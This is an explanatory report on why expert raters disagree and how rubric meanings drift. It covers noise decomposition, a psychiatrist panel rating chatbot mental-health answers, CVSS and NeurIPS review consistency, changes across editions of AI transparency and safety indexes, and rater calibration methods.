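A low kappa or ICC shows that raters disagree but not why, and different kinds of disagreement need different remedies. A statistician can adjust the scores of a rater who is strict with everyone, but no statistical adjustment will resolve a disagreement about what good practice is.

### Harshness, pattern and occasion

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, and divide it into three kinds. Level noise, or harshness, is the difference between raters' average scores. Pattern noise is a rater's particular reaction to particular cases, such as being unusually strict with companies that do military work. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements of the same case, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days (strategy+business,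 *How noisy is your company*). If a score is modelled as the sum of true score, rater effect and error, level noise is the rater effect, and pattern and occasion noise are both part of the error.

Suppose two raters score four companies out of 100 in March, then score the same evidence again in September without looking at their earlier scores.

| Company | Rater 1, March | Rater 1, September | Rater 2, March | Rater 2, September | Mean |
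|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 90 | 64 | 60 | 75 |
| B | 66 | 58 | 64 | 72 | 65 |
| C | 56 | 52 | 34 | 38 | 45 |
| D | 32 | 40 | 38 | 30 | 35 |
| Mean | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 55 |

Rater 1 averages 60 and Rater 2 averages 50, so each is 5 points from the overall mean. The variance from harshness is 5² = 25.

Rater 1 scores Company A 26 points higher than the other rater does (88 against 62, averaging the two dates), but scores Company B 6 points lower. If the raters differed only in harshness, Rater 1 would be 10 points higher on every company. After subtracting harshness, each rater is still 8 points from the company's mean on A and B, and 4 points from it on C and D. The variance from pattern noise is the average of the squares of these distances (64, 64, 16 and 16), which is 40.

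The raters also changed their scores by 4 or 8 points between March and September, so each score is 2 or 4 points from that rater's own average for the company. These differences, squared, average 10, which is the occasion noise. The three variances add up to 75, the average variance of a company's four scores around its mean. Correcting for harshness would remove only a third of that.

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, extends this calculation. It treats the raters and occasions as samples from larger pools and estimates how much variance each source would contribute in general. Researchers then use the estimates to project how reliable the scores would be under a different procedure. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a paper on automated essay scoring, calls these projections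 decision studies.

For the four companies, the estimated variances are 280 between companies, 23 from harshness, 97 from pattern noise and 20 from occasion noise. The estimate for pattern noise more than doubles because it corrects for each rater's own scores making up half of the company mean, which makes deviations from that mean look too small. A single score therefore has a reliability of 280/420 = 0.67. Having the same rater score everything twice raises it only to 0.68, since the rater's harshness and reactions to particular companies stay the same. Having two raters score everything once each raises it to 0.80.

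These estimates are possible only because both raters scored every company twice. If each rater gives one score per company, as in the AI Safety Index, we cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the usual reliability formula for such scores to evaluations of language models. The formula combines the raters' particular reactions and all remaining error into a single term, so a publisher who finds that term large cannot tell whether the reviewers hold different views or scored inconsistently.

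Panels that divide up the work lose more information about why scores differ. In *Measuring medical students' professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum*, each group of students had its own two tutors. The researchers could estimate how students' scores varied over four occasions, but not how particular tutors reacted to particular students.

Kahneman and colleagues think pattern noise is usually larger than level noise, but the proportions depend on the task. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* decomposed the variance in laypeople's ratings of answers to two kinds of creativity test. Differences between raters accounted for 26.6% of the variance on one kind and 56.9% on the other, although the scoring procedure was the same. An estimate of these proportions from one domain of an AI index may therefore be a poor guide to another domain.

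### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The study of chatbots' mental-health answers by Jafari and colleagues is unusual because the researchers measured how much the psychiatrists rating the answers disagreed, then asked them about it. The researchers wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. The psychiatrists rated the answers on eight scales, two for potential harm and six for quality, without knowing which model had written each answer. After finishing the ratings, each psychiatrist gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

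The psychiatrists agreed least on the scales most relevant to safety. The ICC(2,1) was 0.087 for boundaries, 0.161 for likelihood of harm and 0.186 for severity of harm. The pooled value was 0.269, and even the best scale, active listening, reached only 0.295.

They also disagreed more about some dangerous topics. On average, a rating differed from the mean of the three by 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the topics with the most disagreement, but their figure for hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256).

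The psychiatrists disagreed partly because some rated more harshly than others. Psychiatrist A's ratings averaged 4.19, B's 3.76 and C's 3.64. But A and C were 1.69 points apart on the boundaries scale, so adding 0.55 (the difference between their overall averages) to all of C's ratings would still leave them more than a point apart there. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A rated 4 for boundaries.

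Interviews with the psychiatrists suggest why their scores differed. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was satisfied on boundaries if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold answer as a failure. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context. Because a chatbot cannot know a user's circumstances, C gave high marks for boundaries only if it explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists applied different but legitimate clinical philosophies.

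This is convincing for the boundaries scale, because C's stated rule predicts C's ratings. The evidence for three schools of thought is weaker, because each school has only one member and a personal habit would look the same as a school's approach. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have been giving reasons for choices they had made less deliberately. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement was occasion noise.

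Jafari and colleagues also describe the harm scales inconsistently. They first say that 5 is the best score on every scale, but later treat a high harm score as meaning more harm. They cite C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on these scales as a sign of a coherent, demanding outlook. But if 5 was the best score, C considered the answers less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did.

### What an average conceals

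If A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, the same as if two psychiatrists had both found the answer mediocre and given it a 3. If both found it mediocre, the developer should improve the answer generally, but with A and C's scores, the developer only has to decide whether to add an explicit disclaimer.

The average also depends on who is on the panel. Two raters who think like A and one who thinks like C would give the answer an average score of 3.3, while two like C and one like A would give it 2.7. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice. They recommend that raters declare their framework before they start, so that researchers can report ratings separately for each framework. They also recommend human review when raters strongly disagree.

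Publishing grades separately for each camp would be hard for a small panel. If seven reviewers fall into three camps, at least one camp will have only one or two members, and its published grades could reveal who gave them. An organisation that needs a single grade can defend an average as an equal vote among reasonable experts. But it has to justify its choice of experts, and it should publish the spread of their grades so that readers can tell whether the panel was split or agreed on a middling grade.

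### The same people, nine months later

Research on software security provides the repeated scores that the psychiatrists' study lacks. Companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10. The rater chooses values for eight metrics, such as whether an attack requires a user to do something, and a formula converts them into a score. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each from written descriptions.

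The researchers chose common flaws and metrics that experienced users had found troublesome. In one flaw, a web page contains malicious code that runs whenever someone visits. When asked, 58% of participants said this attack requires user interaction. This matches the official examples, since the victim has to open the page. Another metric, Scope, covers whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component's own area of security. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws for which the researchers examined Scope, and one compared people's opinions to coin tosses.

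Years of experience with CVSS had no effect on how many metrics people scored correctly, though those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% had never read them. A detailed rubric also does little to stop raters from deciding on the total first. One participant admitted to choosing a metric value arbitrarily to force the low score that seemed right.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had originally scored. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of them changed at least one severity rating, such as from Medium to High. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Since 24 went down and 27 went up, the participants were inconsistent rather than generally stricter or more lenient than before.

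The 43% figure is probably too high for ordinary flaws, because the researchers chose two of the four cases for having produced less consistent scores than similar ones. Some changes may also have been small, since a score of 6.9 counts as Medium and 7.0 as High. Still, raters who often change their own ratings are unlikely to agree well with each other.

### Two committees, the same papers

A panel that discusses its cases might be more consistent than individuals. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested this in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how they picked 10% of the submitted papers at random and sent each to two committees that did not know about each other. In each committee, reviewers scored the paper, read the authors' response and discussed the paper, and an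 area chair then recommended accepting or rejecting it.

The committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have differed on 35.1%. They disagreed about two thirds as often as chance would predict, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. The overall disagreement rate is lower because most papers were rejected by both committees.

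Discussion barely brought the committees closer. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before authors responded and 0.586 at the end. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so measuring agreement within either committee alone would have shown perfect agreement on those papers. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they had only 3 in common.

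Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 split decisions. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Some committees had disagreed about the value of a paper. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. If close calls count as agreement, the share of inconsistent decisions falls from 23.0% to 16.0%.

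Experiments like this are expensive, so Huang (2026, *The Review Lottery*) tried to estimate the same disagreement from ordinary reviews at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Differences between papers explained 38% to 58% of the variance in scores, depending on the year. The rest combines all three kinds of noise, which can't be separated because the data do not link a reviewer's scores on different papers.

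Simulated committees of four reviewers disagreed on 21.9% of papers, compared with 26.6% in the NeurIPS experiment, excluding withdrawn papers. Huang points out that the public scores were recorded after the discussion, when reviewers had seen one another's opinions. In the model, the resulting agreement counts as a sign of the paper's quality, which makes the committees look more consistent than they are.

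### Facts, terms and values

More evidence can settle a disagreement about facts. If one committee has noticed an error in a proof and the other has not, pointing it out will probably end the dispute.

The CVSS users disagreed about whether opening the malicious web page counts as "user interaction", though they agreed on how the attack works. More technical detail would not have helped. To settle a disagreement about a term, raters need a definition and have to read it. An official definition existed, but many participants did not know it.

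Psychiatrists A and C understood what a chatbot had written and still disagreed about how it should have responded to the user. If a rubric required an explicit disclaimer, both could apply that rule consistently and their scores would agree, but A might still think the rule was wrong. A clearer rubric can thus hide a disagreement about values, because the people who wrote it have already decided the question.

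In practice, the three causes are often mixed. C sets a strict standard partly because C predicts that users who lack other support may come to harm if a chatbot does not state its limits. A trial showing that disclaimers drive such users away might change C's mind. One way to separate the causes is to have raters score alone, then review any evidence they missed, then agree on definitions, scoring again privately after each step. Any remaining disagreement is more likely to concern values. Private scoring matters because long discussion can produce conformity instead of real agreement, as Jafari and colleagues warn.

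*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes replacing general estimates of likelihood and impact with 64 observable factors. A company's assessors would check whether anyone had tested the system for bias and how often biased decisions had happened before, instead of guessing how likely one is. This should reduce disagreements that arise because assessors have different facts in mind. But some factors, such as a model's "interpretability level", still need a definition, and someone has to decide how much each factor counts when they are added together.

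The probability of an AI catastrophe is a question of fact, but much of the evidence that would settle it does not exist yet. Experts can read the same research, define the catastrophe in the same way, share the same values and still give very different probabilities.

### When raters agree on a mistake

Raters who all miss the same evidence will agree with each other and be wrong. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that this happened when the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored BLOOM-Z, an openly released language model from the international research collaboration BigScience. The index gave BLOOM-Z 53 points out of 100. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, a post on the blog of the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, they put the correct total at 85.

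According to the index, BLOOM-Z's developers had not disclosed who owned the computers they used. Lambert and colleagues replied that this information was in the model's research paper, which the documentation linked to at the start. BLOOM-Z also missed points for details of its training data, although its information page linked to extensive documentation.

The gap of 32 points is about twice the average number of items per company on which the two scorers had disagreed. Not all of it comes from missed evidence. The critics counted at least seven points that BLOOM-Z had lost for lacking policies on permitted users and uses, which they thought its licence already covered, so that part is mainly a disagreement about definitions. They also objected to the index's idea of transparency, arguing that writing about a model's possible harms does not make its developer more transparent. They thought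 GPT-4, which scored 48, deserved a zero from a researcher's point of view because OpenAI had disclosed so little about how it made the model.

The critics were not neutral, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. They had also missed some evidence themselves, and later corrected their post to acknowledge that the index did award a point for full access to a model. Even so, their claims about the missing documents are easy to check because the documents are public.

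In correspondence that its critics quote, the FMTI team replied that it would give privacy points to any developer that said it did not store or sell user data. The team also said that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, earned points on six indicators. Lambert and colleagues answered that GPT-4 had received five of those six points even though its weights had not been released. These exchanges are about the scoring rules and do not explain the missed documents.

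The companion post *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* addresses the suspicion of bias against open models. The team had expected closed developers to do much better on some indicators but found no substantive difference. This does not fully answer the objection, because open developers scored higher overall, and a tie on those indicators could still mean that the indicators disadvantaged open developers.

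Lambert and colleagues also wanted the index to show the scorers' disagreements as error bars. These would have helped readers see which scores were uncertain, but would not have revealed documents that both scorers had missed. The next edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), reduced the risk of missing documents by having developers submit reports on their own practices, so the scorers no longer depended only on their own searches. The risk returned in 2025 for the six companies whose reports the team compiled itself. Wan and colleagues used a search agent that caught omissions in those reports, which suggests that the oversights in BLOOM-Z's case were not unusual.

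## How a rubric's meaning drifts between contributors and over time

Rubric drift is a change in what a score means, and it can happen even if nobody edits the rubric. In 2024, for example, the FMTI kept the 100 indicators it had used in 2023, but developers now supplied the evidence themselves, so a score of 50 didn't mean quite the same thing as it had a year earlier.

Contributors may read the same words differently from the start. Raters may become harsher or milder as they work, or revise the criteria as they meet new cases. The publisher may also change the rubric, the evidence rules or the panel between editions. Any of these can be mistaken for a change in how AI companies behave.

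### Different readings from the start

Differences in how contributors interpret a rubric distort results most when contributors divide up the work. Suppose a survey of national AI governance awards a point to any country with "an independent AI regulator". One expert gives the point for a data protection authority that also handles complaints about AI. Another expects a separate agency with its own budget. If each expert scores a different country, readers will mistake the experts' different interpretations for a difference between the countries.

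Eckes studied the raters of TestDaF, a German-language exam, with a statistical model that estimates the effects of raters, examinees and criteria together. The raters differed strongly in harshness. Each was fairly consistent across examinees but much less consistent across criteria, as when a rater is strict about grammar and lenient about structure. If reviewers of AI companies behave the same way, one may set a high bar for safety testing and a low one for governance, and a single harshness estimate for that reviewer would be wrong for both.

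### Raters who grow harsher or milder

Rater drift is a change over time in how one rater applies an unchanged rubric. It shifts ratings in one direction, unlike the inconsistency of the CVSS users, who raised about as many of their old ratings as they lowered. Most research on drift comes from exam marking, where the same people may score similar answers for long periods.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed raters scoring an essay from the Golden State Examination, a test for Californian school students. They estimated each rater's harshness in five successive periods and gave team leaders feedback to pass on to the raters during scoring. The raters drifted towards the mean, so the harsh ones became milder and the lenient ones stricter. This kind of drift improves agreement over time, but it also means that an essay's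 score depended more on who read it if it was scored early.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent drift. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that individual raters' accuracy in marking an English essay varied significantly over time. Novices, experienced raters and team leaders were about equally accurate overall, and their accuracy changed in similar ways.

The effect of drift on final scores can still be tiny. *Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) examined rater harshness across repeated administrations of a large school testing programme. Raters were fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly harsher on short English answers. On English essays, they became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability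 in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that the cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point, on scales that span 432 to 582 points. Measurement Incorporated scores exams commercially and has an interest in such a result, but the study appeared in the field's main journal.

This reassurance may not apply to AI indexes. A student's total usually combines many answers, so drift on one essay trait has little effect on it, but an AI index may depend on a handful of reviewers and publish differences of a few hundredths of a point. If all seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index graded every domain and one became a grade step (0.3 points) harsher throughout, every company's overall score would fall by 0.04. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between the last two editions, and its grade dropped from C+ to C.

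### Criteria that change with the cases

Raters also change the criteria themselves. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine software practitioners grade a language model's output. In the standard task, the model had extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked each answer good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen turned their criteria into automatic checks.

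Practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of mistake, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began with a rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. An answer with one stray common noun would have failed at the start of the session and passed at the end, under a criterion with the same name.

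Some practitioners went back and changed their earlier grades, which restores consistency. Another instead marked an answer bad twice only to stay consistent with previous grades. This keeps the scores comparable but records a judgement the rater no longer holds.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully settle their criteria before they have judged some outputs. Their evidence is a small qualitative study in which each person worked alone and was free to set the standard, so it does not show how far a trained panel with a fixed rubric would drift. Later work has found the same pattern in other settings, and *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed it in both domain experts and lay users, but questions whether it is genuine. People may be reacting to the particular outputs they have just read, and a different set might have changed their criteria differently.

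Revision can also improve a rubric. In *iRULER* (2026), users who applied their own rubrics to real writing samples found logical flaws in the rubrics and sharpened the descriptions of each level. But if a panel revises its criteria halfway through and leaves the early scores alone, the early and late scores rest on different criteria. A panel can avoid this by trying the rubric on a few companies, revising it, freezing the wording, and then scoring every company from the beginning, including those in the trial.

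Wan and colleagues report that they changed a small number of scores in the 2025 FMTI after companies had seen them, to standardise how they applied a criterion across companies. The scorers had evidently applied some criteria unevenly at first. Measuring agreement between two scorers would not necessarily have revealed this, since both could have become stricter at the same rate as they moved through the list.

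### The FMTI from 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. From the start, Stanford CRFM intended the index to show whether developers were becoming more or less transparent, and planned to adjust the indicators as the field changed. These aims conflict unless CRFM measures how each adjustment affects the scores.

The rise in 2024 had little to do with the rubric's wording, because Bommasani and colleagues kept the same indicators and the same standard for earning a point. But the developers' reports could include facts they had never published, and these new disclosures added 14.2 points to the average, which would otherwise have been about 44.

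The index scored the same model in both years for three developers, which allows a closer comparison. OpenAI gained 1 point for GPT-4 and Meta gained 6 for Llama 2, while AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 for Jurassic-2. AI21 Labs published more about Jurassic-2, including the model's first model card, so the public did learn more about it. Whether the company had become habitually more open is less clear, since it released much of the information because the FMTI team asked for it.

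Bommasani and colleagues claim that transparency improved, and their design supports this if it means that more information became public. But the 21-point rise is a poor measure of how much developers changed on their own initiative. Part of the rise may also come from correcting omissions in the 2023 scores, such as the BLOOM-Z documents that the first scorers missed.

The indicators also changed in 2025. Of the 100, 9 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Many became stricter. For example, a developer could previously earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. Other changes made points easier to earn. Developers now had to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and could earn some points by explaining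 that another company, such as a cloud provider, held the information. Because some changes were stricter and others more lenient, it is impossible to tell from the wording alone how many points the revision took away.

The set of companies also changed. Combining the scores that Bommasani and colleagues and Wan and colleagues published gives these averages:

| Companies | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
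| The 9 scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| The 5 scored only in 2024 | 62.6 | – |
| The 4 scored only in 2025 | – | 21.5 |
| All | 57.9 | 40.7 |

The average FMTI score fell by 17 points, but the average for the nine returning companies fell by 6. The other 11 points come from high scorers leaving the index and low scorers joining it. None of the four new companies submitted a report, so their scores are low partly because the FMTI team could collect less evidence about them.

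Two of the returning companies, Anthropic and Mistral, submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The other seven submitted reports in both years, and their average score fell by only 2 points. That figure may understate the decline, because companies that are becoming more secretive are more likely to stop submitting reports. Individual changes among the seven ranged from a loss of 29 points for Meta to a gain of 31 for IBM.

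Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power. In 2025, neither disclosed the equivalent information for its newer model. A changed rubric cannot explain these cases, because the information is missing. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM.

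Wan and colleagues say that the progress made in 2024 has deteriorated, and they list changes in indicators, companies and reporting methods among the possible causes of the lower average. Their examples support a decline at several companies, but their design cannot show how large the decline was across the industry. It also cannot support their statement that transparency is back to its 2023 level, because the averages of 37 and 41 are based on mostly different indicators.

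Summaries of the result kept only some of the caveats. The short summary in Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls the lower average "a significant decline from last year" and does not mention the new indicators. An article of the same title from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, tells readers to keep the changed criteria in mind, but then says that individual companies have decreased their transparency significantly, citing Meta's drop from 60 to 31.

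The agreement rate between scorers barely changed between 2023 and 2024, while the average score rose by 21 points, so the rate did not reveal the drift. Two scorers who use the same rubric and evidence in the same year can agree closely even if both apply the rubric differently than they did the year before.

### Small changes in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) changes its index more gradually. The index had 33 indicators when Stelling and colleagues described it, 35 in the Winter 2025 edition and 37 in Summer 2026. In the latest edition, FLI says keeping the indicators "largely stable" lets it track how each company's practices change. The scorecard shows arrows for companies whose grade has risen or fallen since the previous edition.

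| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | None |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Down |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | None |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Up |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | None |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Down |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Down |

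The arrows follow the letter grades, so they are misleading for small changes. OpenAI has a downward arrow because losing 0.03 points moved it from C+ to C. Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud lost more points but have no arrow.

Ranks can mislead in the same way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had improved from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. In Winter 2025 only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth, so the order of the three companies in those places meant very little.

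Both new indicators, on safety incidents and military work, belong to the Current Harms domain. If reviewers weighted the domain's nine indicators equally, a company that averaged 2.0 on the old seven and scored 0 on the new two would drop to 1.56 in the domain and lose 0.07 points overall, more than twice OpenAI's decline. But OpenAI's grade for Current Harms rose from C− to C and Anthropic's from C+ to B−, so the new indicators are unlikely to explain why their overall scores fell.

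The evidence for an unchanged indicator can change as well. In Risk Assessment, which had the same six indicators in both editions, Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from a B to a C+. FLI had revised its survey to ask companies about their financial and commercial ties to the outside organisations that test their models. A reviewer who learned of such a tie might lower the grade, even if the company's testing had not changed. Robert Trager had also joined the panel, and the published averages do not show whether he graded more strictly than the others.

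xAI's evidence changed because it did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. FLI treats answering the survey as an indicator of openness, so part of the lower score is intended. But reviewers also had less information about xAI's other practices, and some of the fall may come from that.

Even so, harsher grading cannot explain the whole pattern. If the panel had become equally stricter with every company, all the scores would have fallen by about the same amount, but Meta's rose by 0.22 and xAI's fell by 0.52. FLI's design therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that xAI lost ground to Meta, but much weaker support to the claim that a company whose score moved by a few hundredths has changed at all.

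Conclusions about whether grades are high or low hold up better than conclusions about small changes in them. In the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reported that, for the second edition in a row, no company had scored above a D for Existential Safety. The two highest grades in Summer 2026 were D+. Minor changes to the panel or the survey would not turn these into good grades.

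It is also unclear what an "absolute" grade should mean when the danger is growing. FLI's 2026 report opens by describing how much more capable AI systems have become, including one that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. A reviewer could reasonably decide that testing which deserved a B for the previous generation of models deserves only a C for this one. The grade would then fall because the same precautions had become less adequate. FLI says that it tracks practices, but its method does not specify whether reviewers should grade the precautions themselves or how adequate they are for the current danger.

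### SaferAI's narrower evidence

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. It then narrowed its evidence to companies' published safety frameworks, and its researchers said the method had become more detailed. The news site Semafor nevertheless called the second edition "the same analysis" and reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in the first edition.

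Meta may well have written a better framework. But under the narrower rule, a company that does a lot of safety work without committing to it in its framework would lose points even if its practices stayed the same. The reversal alone is therefore not enough to tell which company's practices had improved. Google DeepMind similarly objected that the ratings did not take into account all of its safety efforts.

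Comparing successive versions of the same company's framework avoids most of these problems. Stelling and colleagues examined frameworks that companies had revised and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific. This supports a claim about the documents, because a reader can judge the old and new wording by the same criterion. They add that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment. The same is true of changes to the indexes that grade the companies.

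### Separating the rubric from the practice

To compare editions, a publisher needs at least a version record that preserves the exact wording of each indicator, the evidence rules and cut-off date, the raters' names, and the reason for every change. The FMTI goes further than most, since Wan and colleagues map the old indicators to the new ones and show which they kept, modified, split or merged. Such a record shows what changed, but finding out how many points the change added or removed requires scoring old evidence again.

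Suppose an index's average falls from 58 to 40 after the publisher revises the rubric. The publisher then scores last year's evidence for the same companies under the new rubric and gets an average of 45. The evidence is the same, so the 13-point drop from 58 to 45 comes from the rubric. The remaining 5-point drop is between two years scored under the same rubric, so it comes from what the companies did.

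The publisher could also score this year's evidence under the old rubric. If that gives 52, all four combinations are known:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's evidence | 58 | 45 |
| This year's evidence | 52 | 40 |

Changes in company practice now account for a decline of 6 points under the old rubric and 5 under the new one. The two figures can differ because companies may have become worse at something that only one rubric counts. Since they are close here, readers can be fairly confident that practice declined. If one rubric showed a decline and the other an improvement, the reported trend would depend on which questions the publisher preferred.

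The raters may have changed too. Attributing the whole 13-point difference in the example to the rubric assumes that this year's raters would have given last year's evidence 58 under the old rubric. The publisher can test this by asking them to score that evidence under the old rubric without seeing the original scores. If they give it 56, then 2 of the 13 points come from harsher raters and 11 from the rubric.

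Old evidence was collected to answer the old questions. A report from 2024 might not name a developer's five largest data sources because the FMTI had not asked for them. If the scorers award zero whenever the old evidence lacks an answer, the 45 will be too low and will overstate the rubric's effect on the score. They could search archived web pages for the missing answers, but they could not recover what a company would have disclosed if asked. It is safer to mark such items as unknown and report the range of possible scores.

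How practical this is depends on the index. SaferAI could do it most easily, because its evidence is published documents, and it can score the old versions against its current 65 criteria. The FMTI could re-score its nine returning companies, or a random sample of their indicators, after excluding questions that cannot be answered from the old reports. FLI's reviewers give one grade for a whole domain, so it cannot calculate a trend for only the 35 indicators it carried over. But it could ask the current panel to grade the previous edition's evidence for a few companies, and publish the average difference from the original grades.

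## How raters are trained and checked

Rater calibration means training and checking raters so that they apply a rubric the same way. It can prevent changes in how raters score, or catch them while scoring is still under way. Re-scoring old evidence can also reveal these changes, but usually only after the scores have been published. Forecast calibration is a different concept, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen.

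### From the pilot to the third rater

Exam boards have long used most of the steps below. Suppose an AI index plans to score companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 4. The organisers first ask a few people who did not write the rubric to score two or three companies while thinking aloud. One rater may wonder whether a hotline run by the company's own lawyers counts as "independent", while another gives the same score without noticing the ambiguity. Because their scores agree, the organisers can learn only from the spoken reasoning that the rubric needs to define "independent".

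The organisers then choose example cases for every score, including some near the border between two scores. Several experts score each case separately before they agree on a target score. If their scores differ widely, the case makes a poor example, but the organisers should keep a record of it. Raters who practise only on cases that experts find easy will look more reliable in training than they are when they score real companies.

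In training, raters study the examples and score practice cases alone. They then compare their scores, and the trainer explains why each case deserves its target score.

Raters then take a test on pre-scored cases they have not seen, and only those who reach a set level of agreement go on to score companies. Short tests let many weak raters through. With a pass mark of 80%, a rater who matches 70% of target scores in the long run would pass a 10-case test 38% of the time and a 20-case test 24% of the time. A rater who matches 90% would pass the 20-case test 96% of the time. The test also needs a mix of answers. If the right answer to 18 of 20 yes/no questions is no, a rater who always answers no will score 90%.

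Raters who pass then score the real companies independently, so that nobody anchors on a colleague's score. The organisers mix in some pre-scored cases without saying which they are. If a rater's scores on these cases fall steadily further below the targets, the rater is probably becoming harsher. Hidden cases work well for exams because one essay looks much like another, but an AI governance expert would recognise a leading company's safety policy at once and might remember its last grade. An index could use short passages with the company's name removed, which would suit SaferAI's narrow criteria better than FLI's grades for whole domains.

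A second rater scores a random sample of the items without seeing the first scores, so the organisers can estimate reliability. If the two raters disagree on 15% of a sample of 200 items, the true disagreement rate is probably between 10% and 20%. With a sample of 50, it could be anywhere from 5% to 25%.

When two raters' scores for an item differ widely, for example by two points or more, a third rater scores it without seeing either score. The organisers can then publish the median, which is 3 for scores of 1, 3 and 4. They should also keep the original scores so that they can estimate reliability.

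Double-scoring a sample takes less work than scoring everything twice, as the FMTI does, but it catches fewer disagreements. Suppose an index has 1,000 scores, and two raters would differ widely on 100 of them. If the organisers double-score 200, they will find about 20 of these large disagreements and miss about 80 among the other 800.

### What training achieves

Psychologists use the term frame-of-reference training for training that combines shared examples, practice and feedback. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 for job appraisals, as an alternative to warning raters about common errors such as leniency.

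Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results of studies on four kinds of rater training. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy the most, by an average of 0.83 standard deviations, which makes the average trained rater more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies and found a smaller average effect of 0.50 standard deviations, which lowers that figure to about 69%.

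Roch and colleagues found that one of the largest gains from training was in Borman's differential accuracy, which measures how closely a rater's scores on one criterion rise and fall with the target scores. A rater who scores everyone a point too low can still get a perfect score on this measure. Training may therefore be most useful for errors that a simple correction for harshness cannot remove.

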